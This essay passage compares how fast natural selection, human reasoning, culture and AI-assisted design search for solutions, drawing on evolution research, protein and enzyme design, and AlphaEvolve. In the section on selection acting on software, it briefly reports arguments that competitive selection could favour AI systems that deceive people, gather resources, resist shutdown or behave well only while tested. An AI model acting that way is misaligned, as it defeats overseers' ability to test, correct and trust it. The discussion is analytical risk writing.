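Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general bound. They compare the range of ways a population could evolve under selection with the range without it, and measure the difference in bits. The result is

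information gained per generation ≤ k × N × C

where N is the population size, C measures how much individuals differ in fitness, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. The limits of Kimura and Worden lack the factor N, which for most species is in the thousands or more.

The extra factor depends on selection being weak. If only the carriers of a variant can breed, the variant takes over in one generation, and each unit of the cost of selection yields one bit. Much of that cost only speeds up the change, which adds no bits because the measure depends only on the population's final state. Selection that changes the odds slightly can yield up to N bits for the same cost. Small amounts of information in many genes can then add up to a large total. In one simulation of 40 individuals with 1,000 genes, weak selection maintained 0.088 bits per gene, or 88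 bits in all.

With an effective population of 10,000 and modest differences in fitness, the bound would allow 600 bits per generation, enough to specify a tenth of the human genome in a million generations. Hledík and colleagues think this probably never happened, because some selection is strong and therefore wasteful, and changing conditions can undo earlier gains. Their result removes the mathematical case for a universal limit of about one bit per generation, but it does not show that selection is usually much faster than that.

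### Yudkowsky's 25 megabytes

Yudkowsky (2007) brought the early limits into the debate about AI in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*. He wanted to answer the objection that four billion years of selection must add up to more than human intelligence can match. He used Worden's limit to put the maximum for mammals at about one bit per generation. He then applied a rule that biologists summarise as "one mutation, one death", meaning that each harmful copying error spreads, on average, until it has caused one death, however harmful it is. Every useful letter of DNA therefore needs the same amount of selection to preserve it. With one error per 100 million letters copied, he reasoned, one bit of selection could maintain at most 100 million useful letters. At two bits per letter, everything that specifies a human being would have to fit into 25 megabytes.

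Yudkowsky wrote a simulation to check this, but it did not give the expected result. The programmer Wei Dai rewrote it and found that the amount of information selection can maintain grows with the inverse square of the mutation rate, not with the inverse, as Yudkowsky had argued. According to a summary on the forum LessWrong, the argument overlooked that one death can remove many harmful mutations, because the animals that die tend to be those that carry the most. If animals carry M harmful mutations on average, the better and worse halves of the population differ by about √M mutations, so losing the worse half removes far more than one mutation per death. At mammalian error rates, the corrected formula would permit 10¹⁶ useful letters, millions of times more than the three billion in the human genome.

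In the comments, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that Yudkowsky had confused two meanings of information. A programmer who fixes K bits of a randomly generated program has made K choices, but far more than K bits may affect how the program runs. Yudkowsky accepted part of this, agreeing that evolution can copy a whole gene and then alter it, which changes many letters without much selection. But he still held that every letter that mattered needed protection from copying errors.

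Galeota-Sprung, Sniegowski and Ewens (2020), in *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome*, found a similar fault in the older theory of harmful mutations, which Haldane started. The theory may suit many microbes, since most cells in a bacterial population can be free of such mutations, but it does not suit humans because every human carries some.

Yudkowsky added corrections to his post and withdrew the 25-megabyte figure. He kept the broader claim because nobody sees species gaining thousands of bits per generation and because a dog is no more complex than a dinosaur. The first observation is fair, but it doesn't show that selection can't go faster. A species that already suits its surroundings has little to gain, and useful mutations may be rare.

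### Evolution that people have watched

The longest-running experiment on the speed of evolution began in February 1988, when the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from nearly identical cells. Each day, his team moved 1 per cent of each population into fresh broth, where it multiplied a hundredfold by the next day, which takes about 6.6 generations. After 2,000 generations, or about ten months, the bacteria were growing about 37 per cent faster than their ancestors in direct competition. After 50,000 generations they were growing about 70 per cent faster, and about half of that gain had come in the first 2,000.

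In 2003, after about 31,500 generations, one of the twelve populations began to live on the citrate in the broth, which *E. coli* normally cannot eat when oxygen is present. The team had frozen samples throughout, so Zachary Blount and colleagues could thaw earlier cells and run the experiment again. Only cells from about generation 20,000 onwards evolved the ability a second time, so earlier mutations had apparently made it more likely. The decisive mutation copied an existing gene to a place where it would switch on in the presence of oxygen. In humans, 31,500 generations would take almost 800,000 years.

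Larger animals can also change quickly. Peter and Rosemary Grant followed the medium ground finch on Daphne Major, a small island in the Galápagos. A drought in 1977 killed about 85 per cent of the birds. Small, soft seeds had run out, and birds with deep beaks could crack the large ones that remained. The next generation had beaks about 4 per cent deeper. After heavy rains in 1983, small seeds became plentiful and selection favoured smaller beaks.

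At Loberg Lake in Alaska, people poisoned the fish in 1982 to make room for game fish, and armoured sticklebacks later moved in from the sea. In 1990, 96 per cent of them had a full row of bony plates along each side. By 2001 only 11 per cent did, and 75 per cent had just a few plates. The change took about a decade because the sticklebacks, unlike the bacteria, did not need a new mutation. The gene variant behind the reduced armour is probably more than two million years old, and a few sea fish carry it. Worden allows for similar cases, such as an animal that regains eyes because its genes still contain the instructions.

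### Rates that shrink as the interval grows

If the finches' beaks had kept deepening by 4 per cent a year, they would have been fifty times as deep after a century, or nearly half a metre. Such sustained change does not happen, and the reason it doesn't makes it hard to compare the speed of evolution with that of other processes.

In 1983 the palaeontologist Philip Gingerich collected 521 measured rates of evolution and found that evolution appeared slower when measured over longer intervals. He expressed the rates in darwins, a unit proposed by Haldane and equal to a change by a factor of about 2.7 in a million years. Typical rates were about 59,000 darwins in selection experiments that lasted a few years, 370 in animals that had colonised new places over a century or two, about 4 in mammals since the last ice age, and less than 0.1 in fossils that spanned millions of years.

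The total change was similar across the groups. Multiplying each group's typical rate by its typical interval gives a change of about 3 to 25 per cent, whether the interval was four years or more than a million. Populations often move one way and then back, as the finches did, or stay much the same for long periods, so a rate measured over a long interval averages these periods with the fast changes. Rates are also lower over longer intervals partly because dividing a similar amount of change by a longer time gives a lower rate. Researchers may add to the pattern by choosing to study populations that are already visibly changing.

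The fossil record is therefore a poor guide to how fast selection can work under strong pressure to change. When Yudkowsky contrasts an afternoon of programming with millions of years of evolution, he compares a burst of successful work with an average that includes long periods when little needed to change. Programming would look slower too if we measured it by how much an old program had changed over thirty years. Likewise, *Poeciliopsis prolifica* may have evolved its placenta in a small part of the 0.75 million years available.

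Natural selection is still slower than intelligence at producing complex organs in long-lived animals. Nobody has watched selection produce a new organ within a century, and 364,000 generations would take about nine million years in a species that breeds at 25. But the size of the gap depends on the organism and on how much of the design already exists, so a single figure such as "a million times faster" means very little.

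### Selection acting on software

If slow breeding is the main reason that evolution is slow, selection could be very fast among things that copy themselves quickly. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that this will apply to AI. By a standard definition from the biologist Richard Lewontin, natural selection needs only variation, heredity and differences in fitness, so it can happen without DNA. Hendrycks expects AI systems to meet all three conditions, because developers make many versions, copy from the successful ones and drop the rest. The amount of change depends on the number of generations, and he suggests that many generations of AI could fit into a few minutes. At one generation a minute, the 768 generations in the earlier example would take less than 13 hours.

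He worries mainly about which traits such selection would favour. Companies under pressure to compete might keep whichever systems won, including those that deceived people, gathered resources or resisted shutdown. Selection would then spread these traits even if no developer wanted them.

Remmelt Ellen, who also writes about AI risk, argued more broadly in September 2025 that evolution is a physical process that continues whatever program people choose to run. He was answering the common view among engineers that evolution is a crude algorithm that better methods have replaced. He argues that any code, including the physical layout of hardware, will become more common if its effects help it persist. He expects this evolution to be fast, and thinks the pace of biological evolution is no guide to it, because software can cross the planet in seconds and learning systems produce new code in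 ways that are far from random.

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions, but think this shows little, because the conditions are a bare minimum and a process can be more or less Darwinian in several ways. Most computer viruses, for instance, copy themselves at very different rates but have no source of new variation, so selection has little variation to act on. AI developers make large, deliberate changes and can partly predict the results. They also borrow improvements from rivals, which mixes the lines of descent. Ellen treats the rapid sharing of code as a reason to expect fast evolution, while Boudry and Friederich think natural selection weakens when everyone copies from everyone else.

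Some writers compare AI development to domestication. Dogs and cattle have undergone generations of intense selection, but people chose which animals would breed and often favoured docile ones. Developers and customers could likewise select AI systems for obedience and lack of aggression, so intense market competition would not necessarily favour ruthless systems.

Domestication can be quick, too. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness alone. By the tenth generation, 18 per cent of the pups sought out human company, whimpering for attention and licking people like dogs, and by the twentieth the figure was 35 per cent. Boudry and Friederich's reply is therefore about who does the selecting, and it leaves Hendrycks's point about speed largely intact.

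The comparison works only as long as the breeder can see the trait that matters. A fox that bites is easy to spot, but an AI system that behaves well only while someone is testing it may pass every test, and selecting for good test results would favour it. Boudry and Friederich also make an exception for AI systems that "go feral", reproducing without human supervision and competing to survive. They agree with Hendrycks that selection among such systems could be very dangerous.

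The speed of selection on software would depend on how quickly new variants appear and how quickly their performance can be judged, as well as on copying speed. A program can copy itself in seconds, but selection can't act on identical copies. Training a substantially new large model takes weeks or months, and customers can't select the better product until they notice which one serves them better. Small self-modifying programs that are scored automatically could go through thousands of generations in a day. An AI system whose success depends on how a company performs over a year would evolve only slightly faster than a stickleback.

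## Why thought and culture search faster than selection

According to Premise 3, human design is fast because of how people search. They can test designs in their heads, apply one result to designs they have not tried, accept steps that bring no immediate gain, and tell one another what they have learned. The number of trials each ability saves depends heavily on the problem, so it helps to work through a small one.

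### A wheel with 20,736 settings

In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues, who study cultural evolution, asked French students to make a wheel roll faster down a sloping track. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could be locked into any of 12 positions, giving 12⁴ or 20,736 settings. The wheel's speed depends on how close the weights are to the axle, which makes it easier to spin, and on its centre of mass, which gives it a better start if it is high and towards the downhill side. Moving a weight outwards to improve the start therefore makes the wheel harder to spin.

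Suppose only one setting is fastest. Someone who picks settings at random and forgets each failure needs 20,736 trials on average to find it. Keeping a list of failures cuts that in half.

Natural selection does far better than chance because improvements accumulate. To imitate it, move one randomly chosen weight to a random new position, and keep the change only if the wheel goes faster. There are 44 possible moves at any time, since each of the four weights has 11 new positions to go to. If all four weights start in the wrong place, and the best position for one does not depend on the others (which is only roughly true of this wheel), the average number of trials is

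44/4 + 44/3 + 44/2 + 44/1 ≈ 92

The first term is the wait until any of the four weights lands in its best position, the next is the wait for one of the remaining three, and so on. Blind variation that keeps its successes therefore needs less than 0.5 per cent of the trials that pure chance needs.

Selection takes a long time to spread each improvement. The variant in the earlier example took 768 generations. If the wheel were an animal's body and its improvements spread that slowly, four in a row would take about 3,000 generations, whereas a student's session with the wheel lasted about 20 minutes.

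### Trials in the head

People need few real trials partly because they imagine the results of actions before trying them. In *Rapid trial-and-error learning with simulation supports flexible tool use and physical reasoning*, Allen, Smith and Tenenbaum (2019) had 94 people play a computer game of physical puzzles. Players tried to get a red object into a green area by dropping one of three unfamiliar tools into the scene. If that failed, they reset the scene and tried again. They solved 81 per cent of the puzzles and took 4.5 attempts on average.

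Allen and colleagues then built a computer model that behaved much like the players. It considers only placements above or below an object that can move. It simulates each candidate four times, with some random error in how things bounce, and tries a placement in the game as soon as the simulated results are good enough. If none of five candidates meets that standard, it tries the best one so far. It then favours placements close to those that nearly worked, whether in simulation or in the game. The model needed 4.2 attempts on average, and it did poorly on mostly the same puzzles as people did. It can run up to about twenty simulations before each real attempt. If people think in a similar way, they still use a lot of trial and error, but they make most of their errors in imagination, where errors take little time.

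The figure of 4.5 attempts doesn't include the time it took to build the simulator. Allen and colleagues stress that players can be this quick only because they already know how objects behave. People learn this by handling things throughout childhood, with brains that natural selection took a very long time to produce.

### Learning about designs nobody has tried

Someone who knows the two facts about the wheel can rule out most settings without imagining them. The bottom and rear weights belong next to the axle, because moving them outwards helps neither aim. One good type of wheel also keeps the front weight there and moves only the top weight out, which leaves 12 possible settings. If the speed rises to a single peak as the weight moves out and then falls, five trials are always enough to find the peak. The first two trials are at positions 5 and 8. If 8 is faster, the peak must be beyond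 5, which rules out positions 1 to 4 without a test. The next trial is at position 10, and the search continues in the same way.

The reduction from 92 trials to five depends on the wheel as much as on the person, because nearby settings give similar speeds and two quantities account for all 20,736 results. Yudkowsky would call this search space compressible, meaning that a short description predicts the quality of many designs. A combination lock with four dials and 12 marks on each dial also has 20,736 settings, but a wrong setting gives no hint of the right one. A brilliant engineer would need about 10,368 trials on average to open it, the same as anyone else working through a list of the settings. The advantage of thought over selection therefore varies with the problem, from enormous for wheels and coats to close to zero for a well-made lock.

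Finding out why a design failed also saves trials. An engineer can watch the wheel stall and see which weight caused it. Gwern Branwen's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* compares selection, by contrast, to running a business in which the only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. The owner makes millions of decisions and gets one bit of information about all of them together. Similarly, an animal's death removes its good genes from the population along with its bad ones.

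Thinking replaces trials with calculation. Gwern gives an example from AI research in the 2010s, where the task was to balance a pole on a moving cart. A program called PILCO, which built a model of the cart and planned with it, could learn this in as few as 10 attempts, while standard methods without a model might still not have learned it after 10,000. But PILCO needed so much computation for each attempt that researchers could not use it on much harder problems.

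### Steps that bring no gain

Suppose the wheel speeds up only if two particular weights move together, and moving either one alone slows it down. A process that changes one weight at a time and keeps only improvements will never find that improvement. If it can change two at once, there are 726 possible double moves, and only one of them is right. If it changes three at once, there are 5,324 possible moves. A person who understands why the pair matters moves both weights in a single trial.

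The odds are much worse in living things, where two particular changes to DNA appear together in one copy out of 10¹⁶ at mammalian rates of copying error. In a population of 100,000 animals, that is about once in 50 billion generations. Real populations do better because animals with a harmful first change can survive long enough for the second to arise among their descendants. A half-finished part may also be useful for something else, as feathers probably kept dinosaurs warm before any of them flew. Still, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reasonably describes selection as hill climbing without foresight. By contrast, the builders of the *Great Eastern* kept working through the four years when it was useless as a ship because they could picture it finished.

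### Telling other people

Genes in animals pass almost entirely from parents to offspring, while an idea can pass to anyone who hears it. In *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, Perreault (2012) compares the spread of ideas to an epidemic. The best setting for the wheel is four numbers, which take a few seconds to say. If everyone who knows them tells two more people each day, 100,000 people will know them within 11 days.

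Teaching helps, but people can often learn without it. In *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* (2015), Zwirner and Thornton had volunteers make and improve baskets. They think that people who find a discarded tool next to the remains of a meal can often work out what it was for and how to make another. This is less plausible for more complicated tools, so spoken instruction probably matters more for a bow than for a basket.

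### What the Skeptic gets wrong

In Yudkowsky's dialogue *Surprised by Brains*, a Believer and a Skeptic argue about the first talking apes. Neither has seen an intelligence before. The Believer predicts that groups of brains, building on one another's work, will design complex machines within centuries. The Skeptic assumes this means that brains are about 50 per cent faster than selection, and so might take the lead in another eight billion years.

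The Skeptic's main mistake is to judge a new way of searching by what it has produced so far. Hand-axes are unimpressive next to a dividing cell, but selection has had billions of years to produce the cell, so the comparison doesn't show which process is faster. Selection can evaluate a change only by running millions of tests in the real world. The Skeptic assumes the same is true of a reasoner, but the wheel shows that it need not be. He also assumes that brains can never build anything complicated because they have no ribosomes, the molecular machines that make proteins in cells.

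The Believer is right that brains will speed up design, but he is far too cautious about how much. He predicts that a billion years from now, highly evolved brains will need as little as a decade to design a machine with a thousand parts.

The Believer also explains himself badly. When the Skeptic demands one reason why brains should be so fast, he offers "abstraction", and when asked how that works, he can only insist that a brain looks at a few points in the search space and leaps to a better one. He cannot say how brains will make things without ribosomes, except that they will think of a way. He also cannot say why chimpanzees will be left behind when they are so closely related to humans. The Skeptic accuses him of treating brains as "magic fairy dust", which is fair given the evidence he offers.

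The Believer wins the argument only because Yudkowsky and his readers know what happened next. Someone could have made the same argument for a novelty that came to nothing. One commenter objected that the dialogue shows only that radical change is possible, not that it is likely. Another called it a surface analogy. Yudkowsky agreed, replying that "the debate would have just ended" if it proved anything.

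Abstraction is less mysterious than the Believer makes it sound, since a few simple rules were enough for the model of Allen and colleagues. But understanding how it works also lets us see when it fails. A commenter pointed out that the space of all possible computer programs is not compressible, so the search for a better mind might be more like opening the lock than improving the wheel. Another replied that programmers search only a small, orderly part of that space, marked out by high-level programming languages, and do very well there. Premise 4 depends on whether better minds are in that orderly part, which the dialogue leaves open.

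### Improving a wheel without understanding it

The explanation so far has been that people improve technology by reasoning. Derex and colleagues built the wheel to test another explanation, that people improve technology largely by trial and copying, without knowing why it works.

The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five trials, and all but the first in each chain could see the previous student's last two settings and the speeds they produced. Each then answered ten questions about which of two wheels would roll faster. The average final speed rose from 123.6 metres an hour for the first students to 145.7 for the fifth, close to the maximum of about 154. Their understanding did not improve. The first students averaged 4.6 out of ten on the questions, and the fifth averaged 4.5.

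In another 14 chains, students also wrote down a theory for the next person. Speeds rose at much the same rate as before. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six got one that covered both relevant principles. The fifteen who read only about keeping weights near the axle mostly built compact, balanced wheels, while the seventeen who read only about the centre of mass built lopsided ones. Each group learned more about the principle in its theory and less about the other.

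François Osiurak explains in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* that the test of understanding was weak because it let students answer "no difference", which was never correct. Students who expected each answer to be right about equally often could lose up to a third of their marks by choosing it. When Osiurak's team rebuilt the wheel in Lyon and used new tests without that option, understanding rose along with speed.

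In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) ran the wheel experiment a third time, with 90 people in Gothenburg. The speed of people's own wheels was related to the quality of their written theories, but not to their scores on the test of paired wheels. The quality of the theories rose over the first four people in a chain. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the original test was flawed, because people were trained to build wheels and then tested on comparing them.

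The original students weren't searching blindly, either. They mostly kept the centre of mass in the middle or in the upper part on the downhill side, and Derex and colleagues agree that this sped up the search. Olivier Morin of the Max Planck Institute similarly said in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* that learners "do not tinker at random". A chain came close to the best speed in 25 trials, while blind variation took 92 to find the very best setting. The targets differ slightly, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that partial understanding helped considerably.

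The experiment also did not give any student 25 trials alone, so it cannot show whether passing the wheel along helped. It does show that a group can keep improving something that none of its members could fully explain. This weakens premise 3's claim about testing designs in imagination and strengthens its claim about passing on what people learn.

### The collective brain

Joseph Henrich, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson argue in *The cultural evolution of technology* that even the simplest foraging societies depend on tools that no individual could have invented. "People don't invent complex tools, populations do," they write. On this view, it is a large, well-connected group, which Henrich calls a collective brain, that outpaces selection.

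He illustrates it with two imaginary peoples. Each Genius has a one-in-ten chance of working out some invention alone, but has only one friend to learn from. Each Butterfly has a one-in-a-thousand chance, but has ten friends. Anyone whose friend has the invention picks it up half the time. If a is the chance of inventing it alone, k the number of friends and q the chance of learning from a friend who has it, the share p of people who end up with the invention satisfies

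p = a + (1 − a) × (1 − (1 − qp)ᵏ)

For the Geniuses, p is 18 per cent. For the Butterflies it is 99.9 per cent, although hardly any of them invented anything.

Sociable groups have the advantage only when an invention is easy to learn from others. If the chance of learning it from a friend falls from a half to a tenth, the same formula gives 11 per cent for the Geniuses and about 5 per cent for the Butterflies, so the cleverer group does better.

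Laboratory evidence broadly supports Henrich. According to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a review of the experiments, designs are more likely to improve as they pass from learner to learner when people can teach or talk, and when groups are larger or partly connected. Henrich's best-known real-world case is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia roughly 10,000 years ago. Its people later stopped making bone tools. Henrich argued that the population was too small to maintain difficult skills, but some archaeologists think the Tasmanians no longer needed bone tools.

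Yudkowsky accepts that it is hard to tell how much of humans' advantage over other apes comes from each person being smarter, and how much from a one-time gain when people began to accumulate knowledge. If most of it came from the one-time gain, making a single mind smarter might bring less than the human record suggests.

### How fast tools and songs change

If culture searches faster than selection, we might expect the things people make to change faster than animals. Perreault compared 573 rates of change in artefacts with 503 in animals. The artefacts include arrowheads, cooking pots, clay pipes and pit houses, and each rate is for one dimension, such as length or thickness. Measured rates shrink over longer intervals for both groups, so he fitted a line to each and compared them over equal intervals. Over one year, a typical artefact dimension changed by 2.2 per cent and a typical animal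 dimension by 1.4 per cent. Over 1,000 years, the figures were 42 and 6 per cent.

By this measure, over a year culture changes about one and a half times as fast as biological evolution, and over a millennium nearly six times as fast. Both figures are much smaller than Vinge's "thousands of times". But many of the animals have much shorter generations than people. Perreault therefore also measured change per generation, counting 20 years for humans, and found that culture changed faster over every interval.

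Ben Lambert, Armand Leroi and colleagues got a very different result in 2020. Scientific American's *Pop Culture's Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution* reports that they found cultural traits such as loud guitars, engine power and the topics of novels changing at about the same rate as Darwin's finches, two moths and a snail. They tracked these traits across 17,094 American hit songs, 2,210 car models, 2,203 nineteenth-century novels and 170,577 articles from the *British Medical Journal*. According to ZME Science, about a quarter of the cultural traits kept returning to an average, as when guitar rock goes out of fashion, begins to sound fresh again and comes back.

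The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Lambert and colleagues chose animals that biologists had studied for their fast evolution, and most of these animals breed about once a year. In Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020), Perreault objects that the useful comparison is with species that live as long as we do. Leroi agrees that even the slowest objects in his data change faster than human biology. He defends the comparison with moths by arguing that one hit song inspires the next within about a year, so songs have short generations too. His team also had no data on computers or phones, which he expects would have shown very fast change.

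Neither study measures improvement. An arrowhead can get longer without getting better, and Leroi notes that medical journals cover much the same topics as fifty years ago, though treatments have advanced rapidly. Someone who finds the best setting of the wheel in five trials will then leave it alone, so its measured rate of change over a century will be near zero. These rates are therefore weak evidence of how quickly people can search when they have a reason to.

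### Selection as a check on reasoning

Fast reasoning can also go in the wrong direction, as it did for the students who inherited half a theory. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Gwern argues that slow selection is still needed for this reason. He suggests that many systems have two levels. The inner level, such as a brain, a planning department or a learning program, works quickly but towards goals that are only proxies for what matters. The outer level is a slower process that is wasteful and crude but hard to game, because it depends on actual results such as death or bankruptcy.

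In 2018, researchers at DeepMind trained 30 programs to play capture-the-flag in a video game. Within a match, each program learned from points for things like taking a flag. These points came often enough to learn from, but a program could collect many and still lose. So the researchers also replaced programs that won less often with altered copies of those that won more.

Gwern thinks pain serves a similar purpose in people. Such a check does little to restrain a planner that can turn it off. The doctor Paul Brand worked on gloves and socks for patients who had lost feeling through leprosy or diabetes, to warn them when they were injuring themselves. The patients ignored the warnings. When the devices gave electric shocks instead, some patients switched them off, did the dangerous thing, and switched them on again.

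Selection works poorly where failures are rare or copies are inexact. Gwern doubts that it has done much to improve whole cultures, because large ones rarely die out and their customs change too quickly for selection to sort the good from the bad. He expects traditional farming to be fairly sound, because a bad harvest comes soon and has an obvious cause, but he thinks most traditional medicine is useless or harmful. His argument counts against the more hopeful versions of Henrich's view.

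Bankruptcy also takes time to stop bad decisions. Sears, once a major American retailer, took decades to fail. In that time, a planner that made decisions a thousand times faster could make a thousand times as many based on the same bad assumptions.

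## Selection and design applied to the same problems

A direct test of premise 2 requires timing selection and thought on the same task. Nobody can do this for making an eye or a placenta, but proteins, computer programs and small circuits are more manageable, and researchers have used both methods on all three. They usually combine the two, so it can be hard to tell what each contributed.

### A glowing protein

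Jellyfish and corals glow because of fluorescent proteins, which fold into a barrel and form a light-emitting group out of their own atoms. Biologists use them to label parts of living cells and have spent decades trying to improve them. Engineers usually alter 5 to 15 of the 238 amino acids (the units of a protein chain), because a few random changes can stop the protein from glowing. The most extensive redesigns that still glowed had altered only about a fifth of the chain.

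In *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, Hayes, Rao and colleagues (2024) designed proteins with ESM3, a model trained to fill in missing parts of proteins. They specified six amino acids that the light-emitting reaction needs and the shape of a short stretch of a natural protein, and left nearly everything else blank. ESM3 generated a structure, then a sequence to fit it, and alternated between the two. This produced tens of thousands of candidates, and the team made 88 of them in bacteria.

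One of the 88 was very unlike any known protein and still glowed, though it was 50 times fainter than natural ones and its colour took a week to develop. The team used it as the starting point for a second batch of 96, according to *ESM3*, an account by EvolutionaryScale, the company that built the model. The best protein in that batch, esmGFP, is about as bright as natural ones but takes longer to reach full brightness. The two rounds together required fewer than 200 laboratory tests and probably took weeks or months.

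EvolutionaryScale calls this equivalent to simulating more than 500 million years of evolution. To get that figure, Hayes and colleagues took six fluorescent proteins from corals and anemones and compared how similar pairs of them are with the estimated time since their species last shared an ancestor. On that trend, the difference between esmGFP and its nearest natural relative corresponds to more than 500 million years of evolution.

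The figure measures how slowly coral proteins drift apart, not how long selection needs to solve a problem. The ancestral proteins presumably glowed already, and nothing pushed their descendants to differ as much as possible. Similarly, English and Hindi have been drifting apart for some six thousand years, but someone who invents a language that differs from English as much as Hindi does has not done the equivalent of six thousand years of work.

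Selection could produce the same amount of difference much faster if every change gave an advantage. esmGFP differs from the nearest known protein at 96 positions. If each difference needed one change to the DNA, gave the 3 per cent advantage of the earlier example, and had to arise and spread before the next could start, all 96 would take less than 900,000 generations. For an animal that breeds once a year, that is several hundred times shorter than 500 million years. But most of the 96 changes probably bring no advantage, so selection would not have favoured them.

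ESM3 also built on the results of evolution. Its largest version trained on 2.78 billion natural proteins, nearly all of which exist because they worked well enough for the organisms carrying them to survive. Because the model learned from the products of more than three billion years of selection, pure chance is the wrong baseline for its result. EvolutionaryScale nevertheless makes that comparison, and the odds are remote: about 10¹⁸⁹ possible proteins differ from the nearest known one at 96 positions. *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures*, a 2026 review, adds that ESM3's designs often stay close to known protein families.

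Several bright proteins turned up near the first faint one, so ESM3 had apparently found a region of working designs that neither nature nor engineers had reached. This is good evidence that a model can very quickly extend what selection has produced, but we can infer little from it about how long a designer would need to invent the first fluorescent protein without any examples.

### Enzymes for a reaction that life does not use

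Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions, and chemists have two main ways of making new ones. In directed evolution, they make random changes to an enzyme's gene, put the altered genes into bacteria, measure how well each version works, and use the best as the parent of the next round. In computational design, as *Protein engineering* explains, they calculate which arrangement of atoms would best stabilise the reaction at its highest-energy point, then look for a protein that can hold those atoms in place.

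Selection and design have both long been applied to the Kemp elimination, a reaction that removes a proton from a carbon atom. It makes a good test because no organism is known to use it. *De novo active sites for resurrected Precambrian enzymes* describes a screen of about 4,300 bacterial clones that found only two enzymes able to catalyse the reaction, and their ability appears to be accidental. The drawback is that chemists have to compare their results with natural enzymes that catalyse other reactions, because none has evolved for this one.

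Enzymes are usually compared by catalytic efficiency, which reflects how fast an enzyme works when the molecule it acts on is scarce. A typical natural enzyme has an efficiency of around 100,000 per molar per second, and the best exceed 100 million. Only eight of one group's 59 early computer designs worked at all, according to *Recent advances in rational approaches for enzyme engineering*, and *Emergence of specific binding and catalysis from a designed generalist binding protein* gives a range of 0 to 200 for the unimproved designs of that period.

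Directed evolution then made them much better. One design, KE59, went from 163 to as much as 600,000 after chemists stabilised it and ran 16 rounds. Another, HG3, went from 430 to 230,000 in 17 rounds. *Use of an Improved Matching Algorithm to Select Scaffolds for Enzyme Design* compares the improved HG3 with triosephosphate isomerase. This is generous, because triosephosphate isomerase is one of the most efficient enzymes known, but the improved HG3 does beat the typical natural enzyme. It also looks much like the ideal the designers had in mind. Their calculations had not been accurate enough to find a protein that held the molecule firmly and kept the key bonds stable, and testing real proteins made up for that.

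These experiments also show that selection can be fast even when variation is random. A chemist can breed only from the best variant, so a spread that took 768 generations in the earlier example takes one round. If a round takes three weeks, 17 rounds take about a year. Much of natural selection's slowness therefore comes from weak selection and slow breeding rather than from random mutation.

Better design has since reduced the need for evolution. In 2025 Sarel Fleishman's group at the Weizmann Institute designed a Kemp enzyme entirely by computer, with an efficiency of 12,700, and a further designed change raised it above 100,000. That matches a typical natural enzyme without any rounds of random mutation, although the designs were built from pieces of natural proteins. Bhattacharya, Adornato and colleagues (2026), in *Interplay of stability and dynamics*, studied another highly active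 designed enzyme, which went through only two rounds of directed evolution. Its designers had lined up the reactive parts correctly. But they had considered only the reaction's highest-energy point and not how the starting molecule would bind, so that molecule moved around too much until directed evolution fixed the problem.

Chemists still use both methods for harder reactions. *Design-Evolution Synergy Enables New-to-Nature Enzyme Chemistry* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes combining them to make a ring-shaped building block common in medicines, using a reaction not found in nature. The team included Frances Arnold, who shared a Nobel Prize for directed evolution.

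The Kemp results may also make design look more capable than it is. *Bridging Algorithms and Biocatalysis*, a July 2026 review, finds that designed enzymes still tend to be less efficient than natural ones, and that design works best where researchers already understand the enzyme well, often because they have spent years evolving it. *Scaffold-Lab* tested four general design programs on the reactive core of an artificial enzyme produced by directed evolution. The programs only had to build a new protein around the core, but the standard version of each produced no solutions, although a more specialised pipeline had already succeeded. *Applications and limitations of AI tools in enzyme design* reports that many designs predicted to be stable fail in the laboratory.

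### Programs that a language model rewrites

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, applies selection to computer programs. According to *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), a user supplies a starting program and an automatic way of scoring replacements. The system picks some earlier programs from a database and gives them, with their scores, to a language model. The model suggests a change, and the system runs the new program, scores it and adds the result to the database. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) likens the scoring program to fitness and the language model to a source of mutations. Unlike blind mutations, the model's changes draw on extensive knowledge of programming and on the results of earlier attempts.

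AlphaEvolve's best-known early result was a way of multiplying two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications. The previous best of 49 had stood for 56 years, and reaching 48 took 15 successive changes to the search program. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in about 75 per cent of cases and beat it in about 20 per cent.

Google has also compared the system's speed with that of engineers. Novikov and colleagues report that speeding up a calculation used to train Google's AI models took days of automated experiments instead of several months of engineering, and the result ran 23 per cent faster than the experts' version. In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the system took two days to find better rules for what a computer should keep in its fast memory, a job that had previously taken months. If "months" means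 three, the system was about 45 times faster.

How long a search takes also depends on whether preparation is counted. If a two-day search follows six months of preparation, only the last stage is fast. Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that setting up most of the mathematical experiments took hours. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts work with AlphaEvolve, found that they spent many months discovering hidden constraints and working out how to score solutions.

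To find out how much selection and the language model each contribute to AlphaEvolve, Novikov and colleagues changed them one at a time. In one version, the model always started from the original program, so it never built on its own successes. In another, a single small model replaced the usual mixture of small and large ones. Both versions did clearly worse than the full system at finding faster ways to multiply. Better models also seem to greatly reduce the number of trials needed. FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind system that used small models, needed millions of suggestions where AlphaEvolve needs thousands, although AlphaEvolve also gives its models more information.

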